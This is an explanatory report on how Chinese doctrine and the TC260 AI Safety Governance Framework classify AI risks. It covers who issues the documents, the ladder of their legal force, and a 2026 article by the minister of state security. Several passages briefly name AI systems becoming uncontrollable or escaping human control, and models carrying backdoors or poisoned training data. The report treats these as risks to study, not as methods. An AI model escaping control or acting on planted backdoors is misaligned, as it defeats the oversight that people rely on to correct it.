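# How China classifies AI risk: the holistic national security concept and the TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework

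## Who writes China's AI risk documents, and what force do they have?

Chinese official documents describe AI risk at two levels. The upper level is the holistic national security concept, a doctrine that Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, set out in April 2014. It treats security as one system of many fields, from the economy to culture, under Party leadership, and defines what counts as a security matter and which matters come first. The lower level is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee, has issued in three versions since September 2024. It lists specific AI risks, including biased outputs, AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems that escape human control, along with countermeasures. Every Party and state body has to work from the doctrine, but the Framework is not legally binding.

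### The institutions

The Party stands above the state in China, and the law makes this explicit for security. Articles 4 and 5 of the National People's Congress' *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) place national security work under Party leadership and give policymaking and coordination to a central "leading body". That body is the Central National Security Commission. Asia Society's *Security* (2024) reports that Xi created the commission in November 2013 and has chaired it since its first meeting in April 2014, with the premier and the head of the legislature's standing committee as deputies. It describes the commission as opaque even by Beijing's standards.

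Outsiders learn about the commission's work on AI from short official readouts. At a meeting on 30 May 2023, the commission called for better "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence" and adopted a document on building a national system for risk monitoring and early warning. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) gives the document's subject but none of its contents. The Politburo, made up of the Party's 24 most senior officials, also discussed AI at a study session in February 2025, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised.

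The State Council, the executive branch of government, has the power to make administrative regulations on national security under Article 37 of the National Security Law. Its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* call for faster adoption of AI in nearly every industry between 2025 and 2035. In May 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on the security doctrine, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"). The State Council and the Party's Central Committee jointly issued the National Emergency Response Plan, which covers AI incidents among other emergencies, in February 2025 (Xinhua, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*). It replaced a plan that the State Council had put into force by its own decision in 2005.

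The Ministry of State Security is a department of the State Council responsible for intelligence, counterintelligence and political security, meaning the security of Party rule and the socialist system. Its influence on AI matters comes more from its powers than from any risk document. Article 42 of the National Security Law lets the national security organs gather intelligence, investigate and detain. Chinese and foreign accounts do not name the ministry among the Framework's drafters.

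The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does most of the detailed work on AI. It began in 2014 as the country's internet censor and, according to the Asia Society, grew into a policymaker, regulator and enforcer for all of cybersecurity. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Its origin matters when reading the Framework because the agency that guides the work on AI risk also polices online speech.

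National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, which set it up, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Sheehan and Singer instead describe it as an organisation under the CAC, which is more useful for understanding the Framework. TC260 also issues draft standards, plans for future standards and practice guides. One of these guides covers emergency response for generative AI services; TC260 drafted it in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, also works under the CAC. It released version 2.0 of the Framework jointly with TC260, but the cover of version 3.0 names only TC260.

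### The ladder of authority

Chinese official texts on AI range from doctrine that directs the whole state to advice that a company may ignore. The table lists the kinds of text from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party doctrine | The Party leadership | Directs all Party and state bodies; creates duties for firms only through law and regulation |
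| Law | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Binds everyone |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds everyone, within the limits of the law |
| Departmental rule | CAC and other ministries | Binds firms and people in the regulator's field |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The state's standards authorities | Firms must comply |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The state's standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a binding text refers to it |
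| Guidance | TC260 and similar bodies | Binds nobody |

GB abbreviates *guobiao*, "national standard", and the T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". English reports tend to describe both GB and GB/T standards as "Chinese AI standards", which makes the difference easy to miss.

The Framework belongs in the bottom row. Dehao Zhang, counsel at the law firm Fieldfisher, described version 1.0 as a general risk assessment with guidance for different roles, not a mandatory law or regulation, or a national standard. Sheehan and Singer take the same view of version 2.0 and compare it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary.

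Texts do move between these levels, however, which is a large part of why the Framework deserves attention. The security concept is the clearest case of doctrine becoming law. Xi presented it in April 2014, a Party plenum that October called for laws to carry it out, and the National Security Law followed in July 2015. In an article translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Shen Chunyao on the Future of China's National Security Legislative System*, a senior official of the legislature wrote that the law's purpose was to turn the concept's requirements into provisions of state law. The doctrine has kept expanding since, and the Washington think tank CSIS argues that it now covers nearly all policymaking, including economics and technology.

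The Framework can gain force when its guidance is turned into standards or regulation. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for sorting and grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does. In *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, the European standardisation project SESEC likewise expected new Chinese standards to follow the Framework's basic elements.

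Some entries in the Framework have gained legal force, but this doesn't mean that every entry will become a regulation. Labelling is inexpensive, technically simple and useful to censors. It is unclear whether the entries on catastrophic risk will also become regulations. China has no general AI law that could include them. The legislature has so far preferred to add AI provisions to existing statutes, as AI Safety in China observes.

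### How TC260 drafts the Framework

TC260 has released every version during the annual national cybersecurity week: 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Each comes with an official English translation.

According to the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee organised specialist institutions, research institutes and companies to research and write the text under the CAC's guidance, building on the two earlier versions. The release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technical support. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, from the Korean outlet OhmyNews, puts the total at 26 research institutes, universities and companies. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 list the most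 influential technical organisations close to government, along with leading laboratories, universities and firms including Alibaba and Huawei.

Companies that build AI systems helped write the advice on how to build them, and the regulator that could one day enforce parts of it guided the work. Official media sometimes fail to distinguish these roles. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, credits "the Chinese government" with drafting version 2.0 in collaboration with the other contributors. It is safer to assume that a broad group of experts proposed or accepted any single warning in the Framework and that the CAC did not object. That is meaningful because Chinese officials watch wording closely, but it carries much less weight than a decision by the Party leadership.

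The Framework's intended audience is also in some dispute. If it is mostly diplomacy, its warnings are weak evidence of what officials at home believe. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) opens with the aim of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and of promoting consensus among governments. The English translations also suggest a foreign audience. Sheehan and Singer note, however, that version 2.0 came out at a thoroughly domestic event just a week before the UN General Assembly, and that China presented a different initiative at the UN meetings. They also cite the standards that followed version 1.0, and conclude that the main audience is Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers.

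Their case seems right for the first two versions. Version 3.0 has been used more visibly in diplomacy. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answering questions about warnings from the US AI industry, cited version 3.0 as part of China's efforts one day after its release. The document can serve both domestic and foreign audiences, and the standards work is stronger evidence of domestic intent than the press conference is evidence against it.

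### One word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually means protection against accidents and malfunctions, while "security" usually means protection against attackers or threats to the state. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so translators have to choose between the two.

Translators are inconsistent in rendering *anquan* as "safety" or "security". The Framework's Chinese title contains the phrase 人工智能安全治理, literally "AI *anquan* governance". Xinhua's English service announced it in September 2024 as a framework on "security governance". A year later, Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) translated the same phrase as "safety governance". The cover of version 3.0 translates the word as "Safety" in the document's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Some translators use both meanings. An industry pledge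 of July 2025, which Wang (2025) reproduced in both languages in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, has "security and safety" for the single Chinese word, and AI Safety in China writes "safe/secure".

When a Chinese leader calls for AI *anquan*, an English headline that translates this as "AI safety" may suggest a worry about systems that behave in unintended ways, while "AI security" may suggest hackers or spies. The Chinese term covers both, as well as political control. The official English text of version 1.0, for example, includes threats to "ideological security" in an entry on "information and content safety". The hazard a passage describes is therefore a much better guide to its meaning than whether the translation uses "safety" or "security".

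### No public ranking of risks

Many governments, such as Britain's, publish a national risk register, a list of possible emergencies usually ranked by likelihood and impact. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* compares the underlying assessments in twenty member countries. A reader can use such a register to look up where the government places an AI disaster relative to other emergencies, such as a pandemic.

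China does not appear to publish a national risk register. The nearest equivalents are its emergency plan and the law behind it. The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), the Emergency Response Law, grades the first three types at four levels, from ordinary to especially serious, by factors such as the harm to society and the area affected. The plan and the law are meant for deciding who responds to an event and how strongly, and they don't assign probabilities to possible emergencies or rank them against each other.

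An internal ranking may well exist. Article 56 of the National Security Law requires regular assessments of national security risks in all fields, and departments must send their reports to the central leading body. The article does not require them to publish the reports. In 2023 the Central National Security Commission adopted a document on early warning, which suggests that more work of this kind is done out of public view.

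Outsiders have to infer China's priorities from three kinds of published evidence, each with a weakness. The doctrine sets an explicit order, with the National Security Law naming political security as the foundation, but it ranks whole fields of national life rather than individual AI risks. Version 2.0 of the Framework covers nearly thirty AI risks, by Sheehan and Singer's count, but does not state which matter most to the leadership. Binding rules are probably the best evidence of the three, because the state has to work to enforce them and companies have to spend money to obey them. But regulators mostly write rules for products already on the market, so the absence of a rule may mean that officials consider a risk unimportant, or only that they think it is still distant.

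## Where does AI stand in the holistic national security concept?

AI is one of twenty fields that the concept now names, and it joined the list fairly late. Chinese leaders discuss it as a capability that China must possess, as a tool in hostile hands, and as a source of danger in itself. On AI, the Party's decisions and speeches mostly discuss the capability, while the minister of state security writes mostly about hostile use. Dangers from the technology itself come up regularly, but usually in a clause or two.

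### What the concept puts first

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. Its core is one long sentence that gives each kind of security a function. In the May 2025 white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*, people's security is the purpose, political security is the foundation, and economic security is the base. Military, technological, cultural and public security are safeguards, and international security is a support. The 2015 National Security Law has almost the same sentence, but without "technological", which the Party added later.

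People's security is the "purpose" of the state's security work, while political security is the "foundation" on which, in the Party's view, everything else depends. According to the white paper, without political security the country would fragment and the people would lose everything, including their long-term interests. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put it more strongly in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), an essay for the Party journal Qiushi on the concept's tenth anniversary, where he called political security the highest form of national security and its "lifeline".

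The concept also pairs security with development. In 2024, Chen compared them to the two wings of one body. The Party put the pairing into its guiding principles for the 2021–2025 five-year plan, and *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026) lists it among the principles for the 2026–2030 plan.

For AI, this means that falling behind is itself a security problem. The Chinese text of the white paper lists others' continued control of some key core technologies among the country's risks. The official English translation omits that clause and so understates the concern about dependence. A safety rule that substantially slowed Chinese AI would harm security as well as growth, and officials who wanted such a rule would have to defend it on both counts.

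### From eleven fields to twenty

Xi's 2014 speech named eleven fields of security: politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources and nuclear matters. AI was not among them. At the time, it would have come under technology or information.

The white paper's list has twenty entries. Finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, AI and data have joined the older fields, and cyberspace has replaced information. The list is open-ended, and the white paper describes its scope as adjusting "dynamically" as the country develops. AI is second to last, between biology and data. Politics comes first, which fits the doctrine, but the other fields seem to be listed more by when they were added than by importance.

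It is harder to say exactly when AI became a field of its own, because the Party tends to add fields by naming them in speeches and meeting readouts. An early marker is the readout of the November 2021 Politburo meeting that reviewed the 2021–2025 National Security Strategy. It listed "AI security" with biosecurity, cybersecurity and data security as areas where governance had to improve. By 2024, Chen was treating AI and data as examples of the non-traditional risks that national security must cover, according to the CSIS summary of his anniversary essay. The May 2025 list therefore confirmed a status that AI had gained over roughly the previous four years.

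Being on the list has some practical significance. Regular risk assessments under the National Security Law cover every field, and Chen wrote in 2024 that the leadership had set up coordination mechanisms for key areas. PolicyCN's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes the list's growth as a way to bring more policy under central Party control through the Central National Security Commission.

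But a place on the list is weak evidence of a field's importance. The list has twenty fields and may well keep growing. PolicyCN's account already includes low-altitude security, which concerns the airspace used by drones and small aircraft. The white paper denies stretching the idea of security too far. A more useful measure of AI's importance is what the leadership has written about it, and how much.

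### AI in the Party's decisions and speeches

Chinese officials were concerned about AI's risks before AI was added to the list. At a Politburo session in October 2018, Xi called on officials to study and prevent the potential risks of AI in order to protect "the people's interests and national security". People's Daily was still quoting the line in June 2026, in an essay that called AI a key variable for national security.

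The Central National Security Commission discussed AI at its May 2023 meeting, which Xi chaired. The public readout contains only one phrase about AI, a call for better governance of data and AI, and names no specific AI risk. The phrase shows that AI had reached the agenda of the most senior security body, but not which risks the members discussed. Much more of the readout is about the general severity of the security situation.

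The Party's Central Committee adopted a reform decision of sixty articles at its Third Plenum in July 2024. One clause calls for a system of AI safety oversight. The drafters put it in the article on public safety, alongside workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. This placement matters for the question of regime security because it treats AI as a danger to people, like contaminated medicine.

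The decision also includes a call to "promote technological empowerment for national security", which Zhu quotes in *AI Empowerment of National Security*. Zhu considers this empowerment the key support for modernising the security system. On this reading, the security services should use AI as well as guard against it.

Xi said much more about AI in April 2025, when the Politburo devoted a study session to it. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported that he called for China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own strength and put applications first. He wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". He also acknowledged that AI brings risks China has not faced before, and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

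This is the top leader's fullest statement on AI safety in the documents of these years, but most of it is still about development. For example, the sentence Chen later quoted from the session begins with innovation, industry and applications, then turns to better regulation, and ends with the need to keep the initiative in both development and governance.

The white paper appeared the following month. Its first two chapters, on the international situation and the doctrine, mention AI twice, once in the list of fields and once in a short passage on the "double-edged" effects of new technology. According to that passage, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring risks that are hard to predict, affect national security and social stability everywhere, and may even reshape the international security landscape.

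That warning is serious but brief, and the danger it describes comes from the technologies themselves, not from hostile users. Political security has a numbered section in the chapter on doctrine and then opens the next chapter, which covers ideology, foreign infiltration, Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong at length. Workplace accidents, homicide and air pollution are all discussed with statistics, while the AI passage includes no figures or measures.

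The current five-year plan, adopted by the legislature in March 2026, keeps AI within the security programme. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan list AI among the emerging fields where the state should build up its security capacity, together with cyberspace, data, biology, space and several others. "Capacity" here covers both the ability to detect and contain AI risks and China's own strength in the field.

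Xi returned to the risks at the World AI Conference in July 2026. People's Daily quotes him as calling on his audience to strengthen risk awareness and keep AI safe and controllable, and a Xinhua commentary that month used the same words as its headline. The phrase "safe and controllable" is ambiguous, as *anquan* usually is. Chinese officials have long applied it to technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off or tamper with, but it can also describe a system that obeys its operators.

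### The ministry's view of the threat

The Ministry of State Security writes about AI more often and more concretely than the Party leadership does. Its minister's essays show where hostile use of AI fits into the holistic national security concept.

In April 2026, Chen published an essay in Qiushi on security under the new five-year plan. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the essay's six categories of threat: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by a hegemonic power, separatism, terrorism, espionage, and the technology contest between great powers. AI is not a separate category. According to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026), Chen presented AI's military uses as an emerging front in the technology contest.

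The ministry also issues warnings to ordinary users through its WeChat account. In June, MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) reported one about "AI relay stations", intermediaries that each give customers access to several language models. The ministry warned of risks to cybersecurity, data governance and national security. The warning is typical of a counterintelligence agency, since a relay station can send Chinese users' data to models and servers that the state doesn't supervise.

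### Chen Yixin's article of September 2026

On 13 September 2026 the CAC's journal, China Cyberspace (中国网信), published an article by Chen entirely about AI. In Cowhig's translation (2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*), its title begins "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence". The article opens by reviewing Xi's statements on AI under eight headings. The first three are AI's strategic position, the policy for developing it, and the values it should serve, including the well-being of all humanity. Chen describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement, which makes security more a minimum condition for development than a goal to trade off against it.

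Chen then sets out six risks. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 quoted them at length in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* (2026), and the financial news site etnet gave the fullest version of the passage on social governance. The last column of the table sorts the risks by the three roles, an interpretation that does not come from Chen.

| Risk, in Chen's order | What Chen describes | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
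| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Tool in hostile hands |
| Cyberattack | AI finds software flaws and builds malware faster, so attacks need less skill and money | Tool in hostile hands |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI; Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign products | Tool in hostile hands, with carelessness at home |
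| Technology monopoly | Leading countries use export controls, industry standards and closed-source models to hold others back | Capability China must possess |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms and poisoned data worsen bias; automated decisions leave responsibility unclear | Danger in itself |
| Warfare | Algorithms decide who sees, judges and strikes more precisely | Capability and hostile tool |

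Hostile use gets the most attention, accounting for the first three risks and part of the one on warfare. One entry covers dangers from the technology itself, which are bias, misuse of personal information and unclear responsibility. None of the six headings is about AI systems escaping human control.

The passage on cyberattack drew the most attention abroad because Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that he presented them as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations can now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex intrusions automatically. He wrote that this poses serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure,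 the networks that services such as energy, transport and finance depend on.

Chen's claim is narrower than some headlines suggest. Martin notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and did not discuss China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Misuse of these tools is also a domestic problem for China. A few days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that used Claude to search for unknown software flaws.

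Chen had already raised the worry about infrastructure in an earlier article for the same journal, which Liu Zhen reported on in the South China Morning Post. He called the vulnerability of critical information infrastructure China's "biggest hidden risk" and warned of data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape what a population believes. The 2026 article also names specific models and claims that attacks are becoming fully automatic, and it places political security ahead of infrastructure.

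Chen's remedies mix the three roles. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster progress on specific laws for research, development, application and oversight. Chen also wants more research on chips and basic software. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao adds national data pools and a computing network that processes data from the east of the country in the west. The supervision platform could help against almost any AI hazard, including those Chen doesn't list, while the chips and data pools are meant to make China more self-reliant.

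The New York Times, as relayed by the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, described Chen's article as Beijing's most senior and most detailed account of AI security risks so far. "Most detailed" seems fair for a minister's signed article, but "most senior" seems wrong given Xi's own remarks in April 2025. Caixin introduced the article as part of implementing the new five-year plan's national security provisions, which suggests that Chen was applying settled policy to AI rather than announcing a change.

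Chen's job also explains a good part of the emphasis. The head of an intelligence ministry would probably write about spies, subversion and foreign powers whatever the technology. The article is therefore good evidence of how the security services see AI, but weaker evidence of the state's overall view. By contrast, version 3.0 of the Framework, which the CAC released the day after it published the article, treats loss of control as a core risk, as Martin observes.

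### Is AI risk a matter of regime security first?

Many foreign readers conclude from such texts that the concept turns AI risk into a question of regime security. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, went further in comments to the New York Times relayed by World Journal. He argued that Beijing sees AI safety as adversarial rather than as a shared human task, and would not compromise political security or data sovereignty for an international safety agreement.

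The doctrine gives this reading considerable support. The white paper has a section titled "Taking Political Security as the Primary Goal". It describes officials planning security in every other field from the standpoint of political security and working to stop non-political risks from becoming political ones. Its list of China's core interests starts with state power and puts the people's well-being further down. Chen follows the order the concept prescribes when he puts political security at the top of his AI risks.

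The same white paper also says the Party gives "top priority" to people's safety and health, which seems to conflict with putting political security first. The white paper deals with this by declaring the Party, the people and the country an inseparable whole. On that premise the two priorities can't conflict, so the doctrine doesn't need a rule for choosing between them. Without the premise, that rule is missing, and only political security comes with an instruction to view every other field in its light.

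People's security is still more than rhetoric. The state runs large programmes under this heading and measures their success in lives and injuries. The white paper reports 21,800 workplace accidents in 2024, 11 percent fewer than the year before, and nine major ones, the first single-digit total. This work does not depend on a threat to the Party. The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight belongs to the same category, which is probably the best single piece of evidence against the claim that officials recognise AI risks only when those risks threaten the regime.

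Common security, the idea that no country can be safe at the expense of others, is a weaker counterargument. It is prominent in China's AI diplomacy. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls AI governance a common task that "bears on the future of humanity" and asks all countries to commit to common security. Chinese scholars Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025) build on this in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, interpreting China's whole approach to global AI safety in terms of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security.

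These texts show that Beijing has the language to treat AI as a shared hazard if it wants an agreement, but they don't show that this hazard takes precedence at home. The principle can also serve the contest with the United States. Chen comes close to the principle when he opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and asks for open international rules, but he is objecting there to export controls. Gao's claim that Beijing would refuse any compromise also goes beyond the evidence, since a minister's article before a negotiation may be a way of setting terms.

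The claim is therefore about half right. The concept does put regime security first when priorities compete, so it readily ranks political threats from AI at the top. But officials are not confined to those threats, because the white paper tells them to concentrate on risks that could delay or derail "national rejuvenation", the Party's term for China's return to wealth and power. An AI accident that killed many people or disabled the power grid would meet that test, whether or not anyone intended it. However, the white paper doesn't apply the test to AI, and the doctrine leaves it to more technical documents to identify which AI failures might be that serious.

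The order of priorities would probably affect how the state handles such an accident more than whether it tries to prevent one. Officials told to keep accidents from becoming political threats have a strong reason to invest in prevention and early warning, and an equally strong reason to control what the public and foreign governments learn when prevention fails.

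## How did the 2024 Framework classify AI risks?

Version 1.0 of the Framework lists 26 AI risks, split evenly between inherent risks and application risks. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computing systems, while application risks come from using, misusing or abusing AI. The Framework links each risk to remedies but does not estimate how likely or harmful the risk is. The list is therefore good evidence of what worried Chinese experts in 2024, but it reveals little about which risks worried them most.

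TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is 27 pages long in the official English version. It starts with a statement of principles, then sets out the risks, technical countermeasures, and broader governance measures such as registration and specialist training. It then advises developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government and infrastructure, and the general public, and ends with a table that matches risks to remedies.

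### The two classes

The table below gives all 26 risks in shortened form and in the Framework's own order.

| Class | Group | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms (6) | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
| Inherent | Data (4) | Illegal collection and use; improper content and poisoning in training data; unregulated annotation; leakage |
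| Inherent | AI systems (3) | Exploitation through defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply-chain disruption |
| Application | Cyberspace (5) | Information and content safety; confusing facts, misleading users and bypassing authentication; leaks through improper use; abuse for cyberattacks; security flaws passed on when developers reuse models |
| Application | Real world (3) | Threats to economic and social security; use in crime; misuse of dual-use items and technologies |
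| Application | Cognitive (2) | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical (3) | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; challenges to the traditional social order; AI becoming uncontrollable in the future |

Version 1.0 has no third class for derivative risks, which are wider effects on society, the environment and human control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), written the week version 1.0 came out, describes two overarching categories. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists the split into three classes among the upgrades in version 2.0. Version 1.0 puts most of the social effects it covers in the ethical group.

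The two classes are not very clearly separated, so a reader looking for a particular hazard may have to check both. The Framework treats security flaws that developers inherit from someone else's model as an application risk, although the flaws are in the model. Foreign export restrictions count as an inherent risk, although they come from government policy. The Framework lists the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable among the ethical risks of application, alongside discrimination.

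### Inherent risks

Most of the entries on models and algorithms would be familiar to AI engineers. The entry on explainability concerns deep learning, the technique behind current language models. A deep learning system learns from examples and stores the result as a very large set of numbers. Developers can read these numbers but can't easily tell why they lead to a given answer. According to TC260, this makes it hard to correct errors quickly or trace responsibility for them. The entry on adversarial attacks covers inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to make the model misread them.

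Technical and political concerns begin to mix in the data group. The entry on training data covers poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data so that the model learns errors. It also covers "illegal or harmful information", which in China includes political content that the authorities forbid. China Media Project explains poisoned data as data that leads a model to say something politically or socially harmful. It adds that TC260 had published standards the year before for preparing a "clean" dataset, free of sensitive political content.

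The systems group covers risks in the software and hardware around a model. Developers usually work with shared toolkits and interfaces, and a flaw or planted backdoor in one of these can let attackers in. Another entry covers the computing infrastructure, where an attacker might use up processing capacity.

The supply chain entry is more surprising in a list of technical flaws. It describes a risk that "certain countries" will use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain "maliciously", cutting off chips, software and tools. TC260 doesn't name the countries, but the United States is the obvious candidate. In October 2023, Washington tightened its controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and China's Commerce Ministry complained of "unilateral bullying tactics", according to the state-run Global Times. China launched its Global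 AI Governance Initiative the same week. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text of the initiative opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and version 1.0 repeats much of that wording.

The entry makes sense within the holistic national security concept, which treats dependence on foreign technology as a danger. TC260 recommends developing chips, frameworks and software jointly, releasing AI technologies under open-source terms, and finding a wider range of suppliers. These remedies are closer to industrial policy than to safety engineering. TC260 also tells Chinese providers to comply with export control requirements when they supply models and algorithms abroad, so it evidently objects to other countries' restrictions on China rather than to export controls in general.

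### Application risks

The cyberspace group covers harms that arise online or through everyday use of AI services. One entry concerns officials and company staff leaking internal data by typing it into an AI service. Another concerns AI-generated faces and voices realistic enough to pass identity checks.

The entry on information and content safety begins with false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and infringement. It then lists what these could threaten, including citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security". Ideological security, a part of political security, means protecting the Party's official ideology from rival ideas.

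For a language model, ideological security depends largely on what the model will write about politically sensitive subjects. China Media Project reports that its researchers often found it easy to get Chinese models to produce content the authorities would consider politically harmful. In one case, a model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK hallucinated, or presented invented material as fact, when discussing the Tiananmen massacre. The Framework lists hallucination as a technical flaw, but on a subject like this it is also a political problem.

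The real-world group includes failures in finance, energy, transport and medicine, where a model's wrong decision can injure people or disrupt services. It also includes the use of AI in ordinary crime, for example to learn criminal techniques or conceal illegal acts.

The entry on dual-use items and technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) covers the largest potential harms in this group. TC260 says AI could greatly reduce the skills "non-experts" need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The entry also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. TC260 describes the possible consequences as serious risks to national security, economic security and public health.

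TC260 does not explain how AI would provide this help or say whether any model could do so in 2024. The entry also groups designing a weapon with acquiring one, although the obstacles are different. A chatbot could explain a method to someone who could not get the materials. The entry does show that Chinese experts recognised the hazard and understood it partly in terms of lower barriers for amateurs.

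Both cognitive risks concern what people come to believe. In an "information cocoon", usually called a filter bubble in English, an AI service learns a user's habits and preferences and then supplies more content that matches them. The entry on cognitive warfare describes deliberate influence, in which actors use AI to make and spread fake news, images and video, promote terrorism and extremism, and interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It adds that social media bots can gain "discourse power", a common phrase in Chinese politics for the ability to set the terms of a debate.

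Much of this entry also comes from diplomacy. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. That passage is part of a principle on how AI suppliers should behave abroad, but the Framework uses nearly the same words to describe a hazard for which Chinese developers and researchers should find countermeasures.

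Chinese scholars use the term "warfare" in earnest to describe false news and bots. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (The Impact of Generative AI on International Security), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025) argue that generative AI makes cognitive warfare more effective for a range of international actors because it produces persuasive material quickly and cheaply. They also expect messages to evolve faster than human authors could manage, polluting the information environment for a long time. In their view, this deepens divisions between states and raises the risk of conflict. They treat the technology itself as a cause of the danger, whichever country starts a campaign.

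The ethical group includes discrimination by systems that profile people by behaviour, status or personality, and a growing gap between regions in access to AI. Its entry on the traditional social order is harder to interpret. In the official English version, AI challenges the stability of that order by "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". China Media Project's translation uses the stronger verb "subvert" instead of "transforming".

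Marxist theory probably explains part of the entry, which begins with changes in the tools and relations of production. In Marxist thought, such changes eventually alter a society's institutions and ideas. The reference to fertility is less clear. China's population is ageing, so officials have reason to worry about anything that makes people less willing to have children, but TC260 doesn't say how AI would do this. Sheehan and Singer call the reference to labour "brief and ambiguous", which is true of the whole entry. TC260 treats a change in people's attitudes as a risk without saying whether job losses, new habits or something else would cause it.

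### From risks to remedies

The Framework pairs each risk with two kinds of remedy. Technical countermeasures are steps that developers, service providers and users can take with a particular system. Governance measures involve a wider set of institutions, including government departments, industry associations and schools. A table at the end of the Framework lists each risk with the paragraph numbers of its technical countermeasures and the names of its governance measures.

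Weapons misuse shows how this works. The table refers the reader to two technical countermeasures:

- Providers should limit a service to what its users actually need, remove features that people might abuse, and keep the system within its preset scope.
- Providers and others should get better at tracing the end use of AI systems, in order to prevent high-risk applications such as making weapons of mass destruction.

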